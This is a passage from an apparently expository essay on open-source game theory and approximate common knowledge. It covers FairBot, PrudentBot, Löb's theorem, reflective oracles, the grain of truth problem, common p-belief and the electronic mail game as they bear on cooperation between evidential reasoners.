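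Against a program that always defects, Alice's program cooperates only with probability ε, so with ε = 0.01 she expects to lose 0.01. Alice's program cooperates with a cooperator whose code is completely different, because it uses only the other program's output, not its code. The players don't need to choose the same ε. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that one of them can even set it to 0, since the loop still ends if the other player's ε is positive.

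The players must be able to run each other's code, and each program must halt when the other runs it. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also warns about long run times, which a small ε makes worse. A larger ε shortens the chain of simulations but lets defectors gain more.

### Cooperation by proof

Alice's program could try to prove what Bob's program will do instead of running it. Barasz and colleagues study a program, also called FairBot, that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe programs and proofs.

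Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate, even though they seem to have the same problem. To prove that Bob's FairBot cooperates, Alice's seems to need a proof that Bob's will find a proof about hers, which in turn depends on what hers will prove about his. Slepnev's proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

For any statement φ, let □φ stand for "there is a proof of φ in PA". Löb's theorem states that

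$$\text{if PA proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then PA proves } \varphi.$$

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself.

To apply the theorem, let A be "Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's" and B be "Bob's FairBot cooperates with Alice's". Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation in five steps, each of which PA can prove:

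1. By the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, A ∧ B.

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds it and cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and let ψ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". If PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and the two together give φ. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □ψ → □φ. Combining this with □φ → φ gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. It therefore also proves □ψ, and hence φ. The proof doesn't require following the chain of programs reasoning about programs.

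This derivation doesn't depend on cooperation being good for the players. Oesterheld points out to Filan that if each program instead defected on finding a proof that the other defects, and cooperated otherwise, both would defect. The proof search works like a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the outcome depends on which proof the programmer makes the programs look for.

Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only consider proofs up to some length. Two such programs still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

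FairBot never cooperates with a defector as long as everything PA proves is true, so a defector can't exploit it. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages. The two programs can search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove all the theorems of some third system in which the argument above works. The two systems can differ on anything beyond those theorems, and Barasz and colleagues give an example in which they contradict each other.

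### How different cooperators treat each other

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 2 when defecting would get it 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could have "chosen" to mutate and make its host seriously ill, but didn't. Under the right description of the payoffs, the virus is an unconditional cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma, yet nobody thinks they should cooperate in return by spreading it.

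They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds proofs that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test. PrudentBot looks for the second proof in a slightly stronger system, PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent, because PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against a defector. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and FairBot would cooperate. PA can't rule this out because it can't prove its own consistency.

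Oesterheld examined whether players who rely on different programs would still cooperate. FairBot and the ε-grounded program do cooperate with each other. The ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the ε-grounded program does. PA therefore proves that if the ε-grounded program's cooperation is provable, then that program cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates, so FairBot does too.

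PrudentBot needs a small change, because the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with defectors. In Oesterheld's version, PrudentBot is satisfied if the opponent defects against a defector with at least some probability θ. With θ no higher than 1 − ε and ε no higher than 2/3, the results are:

| Program | Against a defector | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against the other programs in the last three rows |
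|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | defects | defects | defects |
| ε-grounded FairBot | cooperates with probability ε | cooperates | cooperates |
| Proof-based FairBot | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates |

Alice and Bob can therefore cooperate even if they use different methods. However, if PrudentBot's θ is too high, it defects against an ε-grounded program that would have cooperated, so two conditional cooperators can still fail to cooperate with each other.

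Barasz and colleagues construct a series of increasingly "slow" FairBots, which require proofs in increasingly strong systems. If a program defects against defectors and its act depends only on what it can prove about the opponent's behaviour, it will not reach mutual cooperation with any FairBot past some point in the series, so no such program can recognize every conditional cooperator.

A more practical difficulty is that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of some programs. Cooper and colleagues give large neural networks as an example. One can still run a neural network, which is a good reason to prefer simulation.

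### Simulation with more than two players

Simulation gets harder with more players. If a program has two opponents and simulates both with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average. When ε is below 1/2, that average is above one, so the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues show that the program then halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% if ε is 0.01.

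In some games, a player can simulate just one of the others, picked at random, and copy that player's action. This supports cooperation in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where anyone who sees a defection can punish everyone by defecting. The method fails when only the first defector should be punished. If Alice sees Bob defect in her simulation, he may only be reacting to a defection by Carol that he saw in his own.

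Cooper and colleagues propose programs that each start by using a sequence of random numbers to pick their round in an imaginary repeated game. If it is the first round, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, in every earlier round and responds to what they did. It places a simulated program in an earlier round by removing numbers from the start of the sequence it passes on. Every simulation is then in an earlier round than the program that started it, so the process ends. The expected run time can still be infinite, because the same simulations recur in many branches, but a program can avoid this by storing its results.

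If these programs all read the same random sequence, they can support in equilibrium any payoffs the players could reach, even by coordinating their acts, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them to. With separate random sequences, some of these equilibria disappear. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have stolen 30 pieces of gold and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. The other two can limit her to 9, but only if they both hire a lawyer.

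Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. Without shared randomness, each of the others detects a defection at most three-quarters of the time, independently of one another and of whether she actually defects. So they often fail to hire the lawyer together when she defects, and hiring him when she cooperates doesn't help. Whatever they do, her expected payoff is at least 10.65, so she prefers to deviate. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that learns about the others only by simulating them can fix this without shared randomness.

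In a donation game with any number of players, each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from every player's act. In games of this form, the programs can support full cooperation with separate random sequences. They need the shared sequence only where punishments must be coordinated, as with the lawyer.

### Which program should Alice submit?

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that program equilibrium leaves open how an agent should itself learn or reason. It assumes rational designers who analyse the programs from outside. So when Alice decides which program to submit, she still has to predict what Bob will submit, which may depend on what he expects from her. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

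FairBot makes this question less urgent. If Bob submits a defector, Alice does as well with FairBot as she would by defecting. If he submits any of the conditional cooperators in the last three rows of the table, she gets 2 instead of at most 0.03 (with ε = 0.01). She can therefore submit FairBot even if she thinks Bob will probably defect.

This reasoning assumes that Bob won't submit something perverse. Barasz and colleagues describe a "TrollBot" that cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with a defector. They also find that if two programs of the kind they study don't always behave alike, some third program cooperates with the first and defects against the second. No program is best against every opponent, so Alice needs some idea of what people tend to submit. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would encounter a TrollBot naturally, which seems right, since it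 rewards programs for being exploitable.

They also stress how artificial it is to assume that agents can exchange code with perfect reliability. If Bob can show Alice one program and run another, her proofs and simulations are about the wrong program.

### Hidden programs and the grain of truth

Usually Alice can't read Bob's code. She then needs a prior over the *policies* he might follow, where a policy specifies what to do after every possible history of play. Wherever that prior comes from, the loop reappears, because each agent's best policy depends on their prior about the other. If Alice wants to allow for the possibility that Bob is rational, her prior should give some probability to the policy that is best given his prior, and likewise for Bob.

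The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this condition in 1993 for games that the same players repeat without end. Alice's belief $\mu$ about Bob contains a *grain of truth* if it can be written as

$$\mu = \lambda\,\sigma_B + (1-\lambda)\,\nu, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the policy Bob really follows and $\nu$ stands for everything else she considers possible. The weight λ can be tiny, but it must not be zero.

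Even a small grain of truth greatly improves predictions over many rounds. Suppose Bob's policy is deterministic and Alice gives it a prior probability of 1/1000. Whenever he does something she thought less than 50% likely, her probability for his true policy more than doubles. It can't rise above 1, so this can happen at most nine times, however long they play. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if both players have a grain of truth and maximize expected utility, their predictions become accurate and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

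Small sets of policies that give both players a grain of truth are easy to find. Suppose Alice and Bob repeat the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each round has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another. Each thinks the other either always defects or follows "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Let w be Alice's probability that Bob follows grim trigger. If she follows it too, she expects 20w − (1 − w) = 21w − 1, and if she always defects, she expects 3w. No other policy does better than both, so she should follow grim trigger if w is above 1/18 and always defect if w is below it. Her best policy is therefore one of the two that Bob considers possible, and by the same reasoning, his is one of the two that she considers possible.

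But this pair of policies leaves out nearly everything a real Bob might do. The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 that, in many repeated games, problems arise when the priors cover a rich enough set of policies. The idea is easiest to see if Holmes and Moriarty repeat their chase every day, with Moriarty trying to pick the same station as Holmes.

Suppose Moriarty's best policy, given his prior, involves no chance and is simple enough to belong to the set of policies they consider. Then Holmes has an equally simple policy, which works out where Moriarty will go and chooses the other station. If Holmes follows this policy, he escapes every day. But if Moriarty's prior covers it too, Moriarty will eventually learn to predict Holmes and start to catch him. This is a contradiction, so Moriarty's best policy can't be in the set. If Holmes's prior covers only that set, it has no grain of truth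 about a rational Moriarty.

The same argument applies to the set of all policies that a computer could follow. If Moriarty's best policy against a prior over this set were computable, Holmes could compute it too and evade him. So Moriarty's best policy is not computable, and the prior gives it no weight. Adding more policies doesn't obviously help, because the best response to the larger set may again fall outside it.

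### Reflective oracles

One way out is to give all the agents access to a special device, a *reflective oracle*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An agent can ask it whether a given machine M will output 1 with a probability above some number p. The machine may use random numbers, and it may consult the same oracle. For machines that always halt, the oracle obeys these rules:

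- it answers "yes" if M outputs 1 with a probability above p;
- it answers "no" if that probability is below p;
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any probability of "yes".

The last rule prevents contradictions. For example, a machine might query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. The machine would never output 1 if the oracle always answered "yes", and would always output 1 if it always answered "no", so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer. A fixed-point argument much like Nash's proof that equilibria exist shows that an oracle can satisfy these rules for every machine at once.

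This also settles the chase between Holmes and Moriarty. Suppose each asks the oracle whether the other will go to Dover with a probability above 1/2. Moriarty goes if the answer is "yes", and Holmes goes if it is "no". If Holmes were more likely than not to go, Moriarty would certainly go, so Holmes certainly wouldn't. If Holmes were less likely than not to go, Moriarty would certainly stay away, so Holmes certainly would go. The only consistent solution is for each to go with probability 1/2, which is also the Nash equilibrium if all that matters is whether they meet. Neither man simulates the other, and neither can outguess the other because the oracle's answers are random.

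Oesterheld tells Filan that reflective oracles fall somewhere between proof and simulation. Even programs that only copy each other can halt if they use one. Suppose each program in the donation game uses the oracle to match the other's probability of cooperating. If that probability is x for both, the only requirement is x = x, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, and the outcome depends on which reflective oracle the programs use. If each program instead cooperates unconditionally with some positive probability ε and copies the other the rest of the time, the requirement becomes x = ε + (1 − ε)x. The only solution is x = 1, so both programs cooperate.

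A small change to such a program can give the other player a reason to defect. The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses a version called NicerBot, whose probability of cooperating is ε higher than its opponent's, and notes that it is not a best response to itself. If Bob submits NicerBot, he cooperates fully as long as Alice cooperates with probability at least 1 − ε, so she can defect the rest of the time without losing any of his cooperation.

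Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their set of policies includes every policy that a computer could follow with the oracle's help, including every ordinary computable policy. They prove that an agent's best policy is also in the set if the agent's prior over the set can be approximated from below by a computer with unlimited time. Any agent with such a prior therefore has a grain of truth, even if the others are equally powerful agents who reason in the same way.

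Nachbar's argument fails here because it requires a policy that reliably defeats Moriarty's. Holmes can ask the oracle where Moriarty will go, but the oracle may answer at random when the answer matters most, so Holmes can't be sure of evading Moriarty.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Cole Wyeth and co-authors, 2025) extends this work to games in which players move in any order and may not know the rules. For unknown games, the solution uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. The policies of agents who act this way also belong to the set, so the agents give each other's policies positive probability. "Limit-computable" means that a computer could approximate the solution by repeatedly revising its answers. Each answer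 eventually stops changing, but the computer may never be able to tell that it has, so no real agent could simply run the solution and wait for the result.

The agents in these results don't need to know each other's priors, values or decision theories, since the set includes any policy a computer could follow, whatever reasoning led to it. But they must all consult the same oracle. Suppose Alice and Bob run the copying programs, but her oracle is one on which both cooperate and his is one on which both defect. Then she cooperates and he defects, and each has predicted the other wrongly. Many different oracles satisfy the rules, so the agents would have to agree on one, and the rules don't specify which.

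A grain of truth also doesn't guarantee cooperation. An agent of this kind treats the other agent as part of its environment and looks for the best response, so it defects in a single donation game. If Alice used evidential decision theory, she would also need beliefs about how Bob's act varies with her own. Wyeth and co-authors begin to address this by constructing an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which they propose studying further.

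Even with such beliefs, a small grain of truth would do little to help Alice if she and Bob meet only once. If she gives his true policy a probability of 1/1000, she may be badly surprised up to nine times before she can predict him, and their only round could be one of those surprises.

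## How close to common knowledge must agents be to cooperate?

Alice and Bob could cooperate in the donation game if they had common knowledge that both are evidential reasoners who think alike. Agents who meet only once will rarely have such common knowledge. More often, each is fairly sure that the other reasons this way, and fairly sure that the other is fairly sure, and so on, with some doubt at every level. Whether that doubt matters depends mainly on how much a donor gives up compared with how much the recipient gains.

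### A threshold for evidential reasoners

As in the earlier examples, we assume that agents in the same position choose alike and that everyone else defects. An agent is in that position if it uses evidential decision theory and has sufficient reason to cooperate.

Suppose Alice is evidential and gives probability π to Bob being in this position. If she is in it too, the gap between her two conditional probabilities is π, so she has sufficient reason to cooperate if

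$$\pi \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

(If the two are equal she is indifferent, and we let her cooperate.) The condition refers to itself. To be in the position, an agent must be evidential and give a probability of at least c/b to the other agent being in the position. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of Alice's and Bob's types that pass this test, then

$$G_A = \{\text{evidential types of Alice that give } G_B \text{ probability at least } c/b\},$$

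and the same holds for $G_B$ with the names swapped.

In a finite table of types, we can find these sets by elimination. We start with all the evidential types, remove any that give too little probability to the other agent's remaining types, and repeat until nothing changes. In the first table of types for Alice and Bob, evidential Alice gave probability 0.6 to Bob being evidential, and evidential Bob gave 0.7 to Alice being evidential. If c/b = 1/3, both types remain. If c/b = 0.65, we remove evidential Alice in the first round because 0.6 is too low. Evidential Bob remains after that round, but we remove him in the second because his 0.7 was for the type of Alice we just removed.

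Elimination finds the largest sets that satisfy the condition. The empty sets also satisfy it, because if nobody is in the position, no agent can assign enough probability to the other agent being in it. So it is also consistent for everyone to defect. Choosing the largest sets is a further stipulation, but it fits the idea behind superrationality, since every agent in them expects to do at least as well if they all cooperate as if they all defect.

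### Common p-belief

The test is an instance of *common p-belief*, a concept that Dov Monderer and Dov Samet developed to describe groups that nearly have common knowledge. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives that fact a probability of at least p, and so on without end. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) gives an equivalent definition that avoids the endless list.

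*Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines common p-belief using p-evident events. An event F is *p-evident* if, whenever it is true, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. An event E is common p-belief if some p-evident event F is true, and everyone gives E a probability of at least p whenever F is true.

One such F is enough to establish every order of belief. Whenever F is true, everyone assigns probability at least p to both E and F. Since F implies that everyone assigns E at least p, everyone also assigns at least p to that fact, which gives the second order. Repeating this step gives the third order, the fourth, and so on. Conversely, if the endless list holds, we can let F be the event that it holds. Each condition on the list is at least as strict as the one before, so the probabilities a person assigns to them tend to the probability that they all hold. Everyone therefore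 assigns the whole list at least p, which makes F p-evident. Monderer and Samet's proof allowed each person at most countably many possible signals, and Kajii and Morris remove that restriction.

Let p = c/b, let E be "both Alice and Bob are evidential", and let F be "Alice's type is in $G_A$ and Bob's is in $G_B$". When F is true, each agent knows that its own type passes the test and assigns probability at least p to the other's passing, so F is p-evident. Everyone who passes is evidential, so when F is true, both agents also assign probability at least p to E. Conversely, if E is common p-belief, both types survive the elimination. Both agents therefore pass the test exactly when it is common p-belief that both are evidential.

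The correspondence works because E consists of one condition on each agent's own type. Oyama (2015) calls such events "simple" in the lecture slides *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*. An agent who knows its own type can give a simple event positive probability only if it meets the condition on that type, which is why the test first requires the agent to be evidential.

With b = 3 and c = 1, common 1/3-belief is enough for cooperation. When c is close to b, the agents need something close to common 1-belief, which is essentially common knowledge. Kajii and Morris report that many economic outcomes resemble those under common knowledge when p is close to 1. In the donation game, agents can cooperate at a much lower p if c is small relative to b.

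The probability p applies to the whole test, not to each clause separately. Suppose c/b is 1/2, and Alice gives a probability of 0.7 to Bob being evidential and 0.7 to his having a high enough opinion of her. Each probability is above 1/2, but the probability that both are true could be as low as 0.4, in which case she defects.

### Small errors and the importance of one half

Kajii and Morris describe a setting in which very small errors destroy common p-belief. Two people each observe a number on a circle of length 1. Given one person's number, the other's is equally likely to be anywhere within ε of it.

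We can adapt this by letting an agent's number describe its way of reasoning. Suppose agents in one stretch covering a tenth of the circle are causal reasoners and the rest are evidential. Let ε be 0.01, so each agent knows the other's way of reasoning very precisely.

An evidential agent right next to the causal stretch gives probability 1/2 to the other agent being evidential. If c/b is at most 1/2, even this agent passes the test, so every evidential agent can cooperate. If c/b is 3/5, an agent passes the first round only if its distance from the causal stretch is at least

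$$(2p-1)\,\varepsilon = 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.002.$$

The agents nearer than that defect, so those just beyond them border on defectors and face the same problem. Each round removes another 0.002 from both ends of the evidential stretch, and after at most 225 rounds no cooperators remain. Even agents on the far side of the circle defect, although they are certain that the other agent is evidential, certain that the other agent is certain of this, and so on for many orders. If ε were zero, all the evidential agents could cooperate at any ratio up to 1.

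Lederman's sailboat argument seems less of a problem by this standard. Roman's threshold for pressing was 1/11, well below 1/2, so small errors in how tall the mast looks would not stop the players from pressing, as long as the errors are about equally likely in either direction.

### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows a similar collapse when agents exchange information. Two players (Lizzi and Joanna in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*) face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. In the first game, which has probability 0.51, both should choose A. In the second, each player gains if both choose B, but a player who chooses B alone loses more than that gain.

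Lizzi knows which game they are playing. If it is the second, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer confirms the message, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer sent and chooses an action.

Rubinstein showed that if Lizzi chooses A in the first game, both players also choose A in the second, however many messages have arrived. If Joanna has received nothing, she thinks they are probably playing the first game, so she chooses A. If Lizzi has sent one message and received no reply, either her message or Joanna's confirmation was lost. Her message is more likely to have been lost, because the confirmation could be lost only if the message arrived. Lizzi therefore thinks that Joanna probably received nothing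 and will choose A, which makes B too risky, so Lizzi chooses A. If Joanna's first confirmation goes unanswered, she reasons the same way about Lizzi, and the argument repeats for any number of messages. Even after a thousand messages, when each player knows a great deal about what the other knows, both still choose A.

### Messages about decision theories

Alice and Bob can play a version of this game in which the messages are about Alice's decision theory. Suppose it is common knowledge that Bob is evidential, and he initially assigns probability 0.3 to Alice being evidential. If she is, her computer sends him a message saying so. Their computers then confirm each other's messages until one fails to arrive. Each message has probability e of failing.

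An agent who is still waiting for a reply considers two possibilities. Its last message failed, or it arrived and the reply failed. These have relative probabilities e and (1 − e)e, so the probability that its message arrived is

$$\frac{(1-e)e}{e+(1-e)e} = \frac{1-e}{2-e}.$$

If e is 0.1, this is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.474. It stays the same however many earlier messages have arrived.

Suppose first that c/b is 3/5, and go through the agents in order:

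1. A Bob with no message gives only 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04, to Alice being evidential. He defects.
2. An Alice waiting for her first reply knows that Bob defects if her message failed. He might cooperate if it arrived, but the probability of that is at most 0.474, which is below 0.6. She defects.
3. A Bob who has received one message and is waiting for an answer knows that Alice is evidential. But if his confirmation failed, she is the Alice in step 2, who defects. So he too gives at most 0.474 to her cooperating, and he defects.

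The same reasoning applies at each later step. If every agent who has exchanged fewer messages defects, the next agent assigns a probability of at most 0.474 to the other cooperating, so it defects too. Cooperation therefore fails at every finite order.

With c/b = 1/3, the second step has a different result. An Alice waiting for her first reply needs a probability of only 1/3, so 0.474 is enough if the Bob who received her message cooperates. He can, because both of the Alices he considers possible are evidential and pass the test. The table gives the probability that the other agent passes.

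| Agent | c/b = 1/3 | c/b = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, no message | 0.04, defects | at most 0.04, defects |
| Alice, no reply yet | 0.474, cooperates | at most 0.474, defects |
| Bob, one message | 1, cooperates | at most 0.474, defects |
| Alice, one reply | 1, cooperates | at most 0.474, defects |

The fixed-point definition gives the same result without the chain. In any proposed group of cooperators that leaves out the Bob with no message, one member has exchanged fewer messages than any other. That member passes only if c/b is at most (1 − e)/(2 − e), which is below 1/2 for any positive e. More reliable mail therefore barely helps. Cutting the failure rate from one in ten messages to one in a thousand raises the limit only from 0.474 to 0.4997. If the mail never fails, the limit jumps to 1.

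Even at c/b = 1/3, the agents do not always match. If Alice's first message fails, she cooperates and Bob defects. Morris and Shin (1996) note in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that perfect coordination requires common knowledge. An evidential Alice can do without perfect coordination, accepting a small risk of cooperating alone because c is small relative to b.

Bob's initial belief matters because the collapse starts with him. With c/b = 3/5 and e = 0.1, if he initially assigned a probability of at least 0.9375 to Alice being evidential, he would still assign at least 0.6 after receiving no message. Every evidential agent could then cooperate, with or without messages. More reliable mail makes this harder, because silence becomes stronger evidence that Alice is causal. If e were 0.01, Bob's initial probability would need to be at least about 0.993.

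Much of the difficulty comes from the confirmations themselves, because an agent who expects one and doesn't get it goes from thinking their message probably arrived to thinking it probably didn't. Suppose instead that Alice's computer sends one message and nobody can reply. An evidential Alice then assigns probability 0.9 to Bob having received it, and a Bob who received it is certain about her. Both pass the test at any c/b up to 0.9, including 3/5. They have fewer orders of knowledge than agents who have exchanged a hundred messages, but a higher degree of common belief.

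*Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of Rubinstein's game, finds that coordination still fails when messages are timed more realistically, and when a group of more than two players holds public meetings that not everyone attends. It adds that the failure may persist when players decide for themselves whether to communicate, so people may not be able to avoid the problem just by not confirming their messages.

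Evidential agents might also escape by choosing a policy before any messages go out, which is how Oesterheld dealt with the devious postal worker. Let b = 5 and c = 3, and consider the policy "if you are evidential and have sent or received a message, cooperate". If both follow it, an evidential Alice expects 5 × 0.9 − 3 = 1.5 and Bob expects 5 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.27 = 0.69, while both get 0 if everyone defects. If Alice then hears nothing, the policy requires her to cooperate even though she now expects to lose 0.63 by doing so. Bob therefore has to believe both that she is evidential and that she sticks to her policies. The second belief concerns a further fact about her decision theory, which the messages in this example don't convey.

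### When agents in the same position do not always match

The threshold has assumed that agents in the same position always make the same choice. Suppose instead that Bob, if he is in Alice's position, mirrors her choice with probability s and otherwise chooses independently of her. The gap between her two conditional probabilities then falls from π to sπ, and the test becomes

$$\pi \ge \frac{c}{s\,b}.$$

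The agents now need common p-belief with p = c/(sb), and s has to be common knowledge too. If s is below c/b, the required p is above 1, so they would defect even with common knowledge that both are evidential.

Imperfect matching can also make cooperation collapse again in the mail game. With c/b = 1/3 and e = 0.1, cooperation survived because the required p, 1/3, was below 0.474. If s is 0.71, the required p rises to about 0.469 and cooperation still survives. But if s is 0.70, the required p is about 0.476, and every agent defects however many messages arrive. This small change in how alike the agents are has the same effect as a large change in what they know.

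### Doubts at very high orders

In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that sensitivity to high-order beliefs extends beyond Rubinstein's example. They use a game in which two players each choose whether to attack. A player who attacks gets θ if the other also attacks and θ − 1 otherwise, and a player who doesn't attack gets 0. If it is common knowledge that θ is 2/5, a player should attack if the other will attack with a probability of at least 3/5, so attacking and not attacking are both rationalizable.

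They then embed this game in two mail games where each message fails with probability 1/2. An agent that has received no reply believes with probability 2/3 that its last message failed.

- In the first mail game, θ might have been −2/5, which makes attacking a mistake whatever the other player does. A player with no message doesn't attack, and neither does anyone further along the chain.
- In the second, θ might have been 6/5, which makes attacking best whatever the other player does. A player with no message attacks. The next gives 2/3 to facing that player, which is above 3/5, so she attacks as well, and so does everyone after her.

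After a million messages, each player in both mail games knows that θ is 2/5, knows that the other player knows it, and so on for about a million orders. The only rationalizable act is to attack in one game and not to attack in the other.

Their theorem generalizes this. It concerns games with finitely many acts and a *richness* assumption, which requires that each act be strictly dominant under some possible payoffs. Take any type t from a finite model and any act a that is rationalizable for t. Then there is a sequence of types $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ such that

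$$t_m \to t \quad\text{and}\quad a \text{ is the only rationalizable act for every } t_m.$$

Here the arrow means that the beliefs at each order converge to those of t. The proof keeps the lower orders of belief nearly fixed and changes the higher ones. The chain ends with players for whom some act is dominant, and the construction makes everyone else respond to them. So if an observer knows a player's beliefs only up to some finite order, and several acts are rationalizable, the observer can't rule out, for any of those acts, that further information would make it the only rationalizable one.

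This does not affect a causal Alice in the donation game. Defecting is her only rationalizable act when the payoffs are common knowledge, and Weinstein and Yildiz show that small changes in beliefs don't change a uniquely rationalizable act. Like Epstein's theorem, theirs does not directly cover an evidential Alice, whose beliefs about Bob's act change with the act she considers.

The mail game still gives her reason for similar caution. If c/b stays at 1/3 but messages fail with probability 0.6, an agent waiting for a reply assigns a probability of only 0.286 to its message having arrived, and a Bob with no message assigns about 0.2 to Alice being evidential. Both are below 1/3, so cooperation fails, although it survived at the same ratio when messages were more reliable. Even if the first ten messages happen to arrive, giving the agents many orders of knowledge that both are evidential,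 they defect.

Remote doubts about decision theories are more likely to destroy cooperation than to create it. In the attack game, a player who attacks whatever happens can start a chain of attacks. But if Alice cooperates whatever happens, an evidential Bob has no reason to cooperate, because his choice gives him no evidence about hers.

### Are such beliefs too contrived to matter?

One reply is that such beliefs are very improbable. With a failure rate of 0.6, the first ten messages all arrive only about once in 10,000 tries. Weinstein and Yildiz discuss another 1997 article by Kajii and Morris, in which two models are close only if their *prior* probabilities are similar. Under that standard, nearby models can still select not attacking when θ is 2/5, but none can select attacking. Weinstein and Yildiz answer that the standard suits situations in which the players really had common priors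 at some earlier stage. They are interested in players who simply find themselves with beliefs of various orders. Gul's objection to the common prior showed that Alice and Bob are in that situation, so calling their beliefs improbable requires a prior that they may not share.

Requiring a common prior would not remove the problem either. Weinstein and Yildiz show that types with a single rationalizable act are still dense among the types from finite models with common priors, so there is one arbitrarily close to any type from such a model.

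The richness assumption is more open to criticism. In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta (2013) points out that it essentially drops all common knowledge about payoffs, and calls this an "unnecessarily demanding robustness test" in many settings. If everyone knows that nobody could have a dominant reason to choose a certain act, then no chain of beliefs can end in someone who has such a reason. In the donation game, though, the chain towards defection ends in a causal reasoner, who is the person Alice and Bob are worried about. Weinstein and Yildiz obtain a similar result for repeated games in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, even when the players believe that the payoffs of the repeated game are common knowledge.

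The theorem also assumes that players reason through as many orders as the argument requires. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) challenges it by allowing for slightly naive players. People may be more than slightly naive. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020), participants tried to coordinate when they had very few orders of shared knowledge, despite large penalties.

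A different response is to change what counts as "close". Measuring closeness at each order separately suits an observer who can learn only finitely many orders of belief. Monderer and Samet instead treat situations as close when people would behave similarly in them. Weinstein and Yildiz regard the two approaches as complementary. The second is more useful for Alice and Bob, because they pass the test exactly when they have common c/b-belief that both are evidential, while the number of messages they have exchanged is a poor guide to whether they will cooperate.

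Whether information is public matters, as well as how accurate it is. Weinstein and Yildiz describe an example by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which each player has a very accurate private signal about θ and a much less accurate public one. The players still rely heavily on the public signal, because it is a better guide to what the other will do. A sufficiently high or low public signal can make either act the only rationalizable one. Similarly, a rough public survey of decision theories may support cooperation better than excellent private information about Bob.

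### Cooperation between distant agents

Johannes Treutlein has modelled doubt about other agents for the case that interested Oesterheld, in which agents in distant parts of the universe help each other without any contact. In Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, each of n players lives in a separate universe and has a type, which describes its values and circumstances. The model rests on several assumptions:

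- There is a common prior over types.
- A player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the players.
- Only types matter, so a player has the same beliefs about every other player.

If all players of the same type follow the same plan, a player of type t expects

$$EU_t(\alpha) = u_{t,t}(\alpha_t) + (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid t)\, u_{t',t}(\alpha_{t'}).$$

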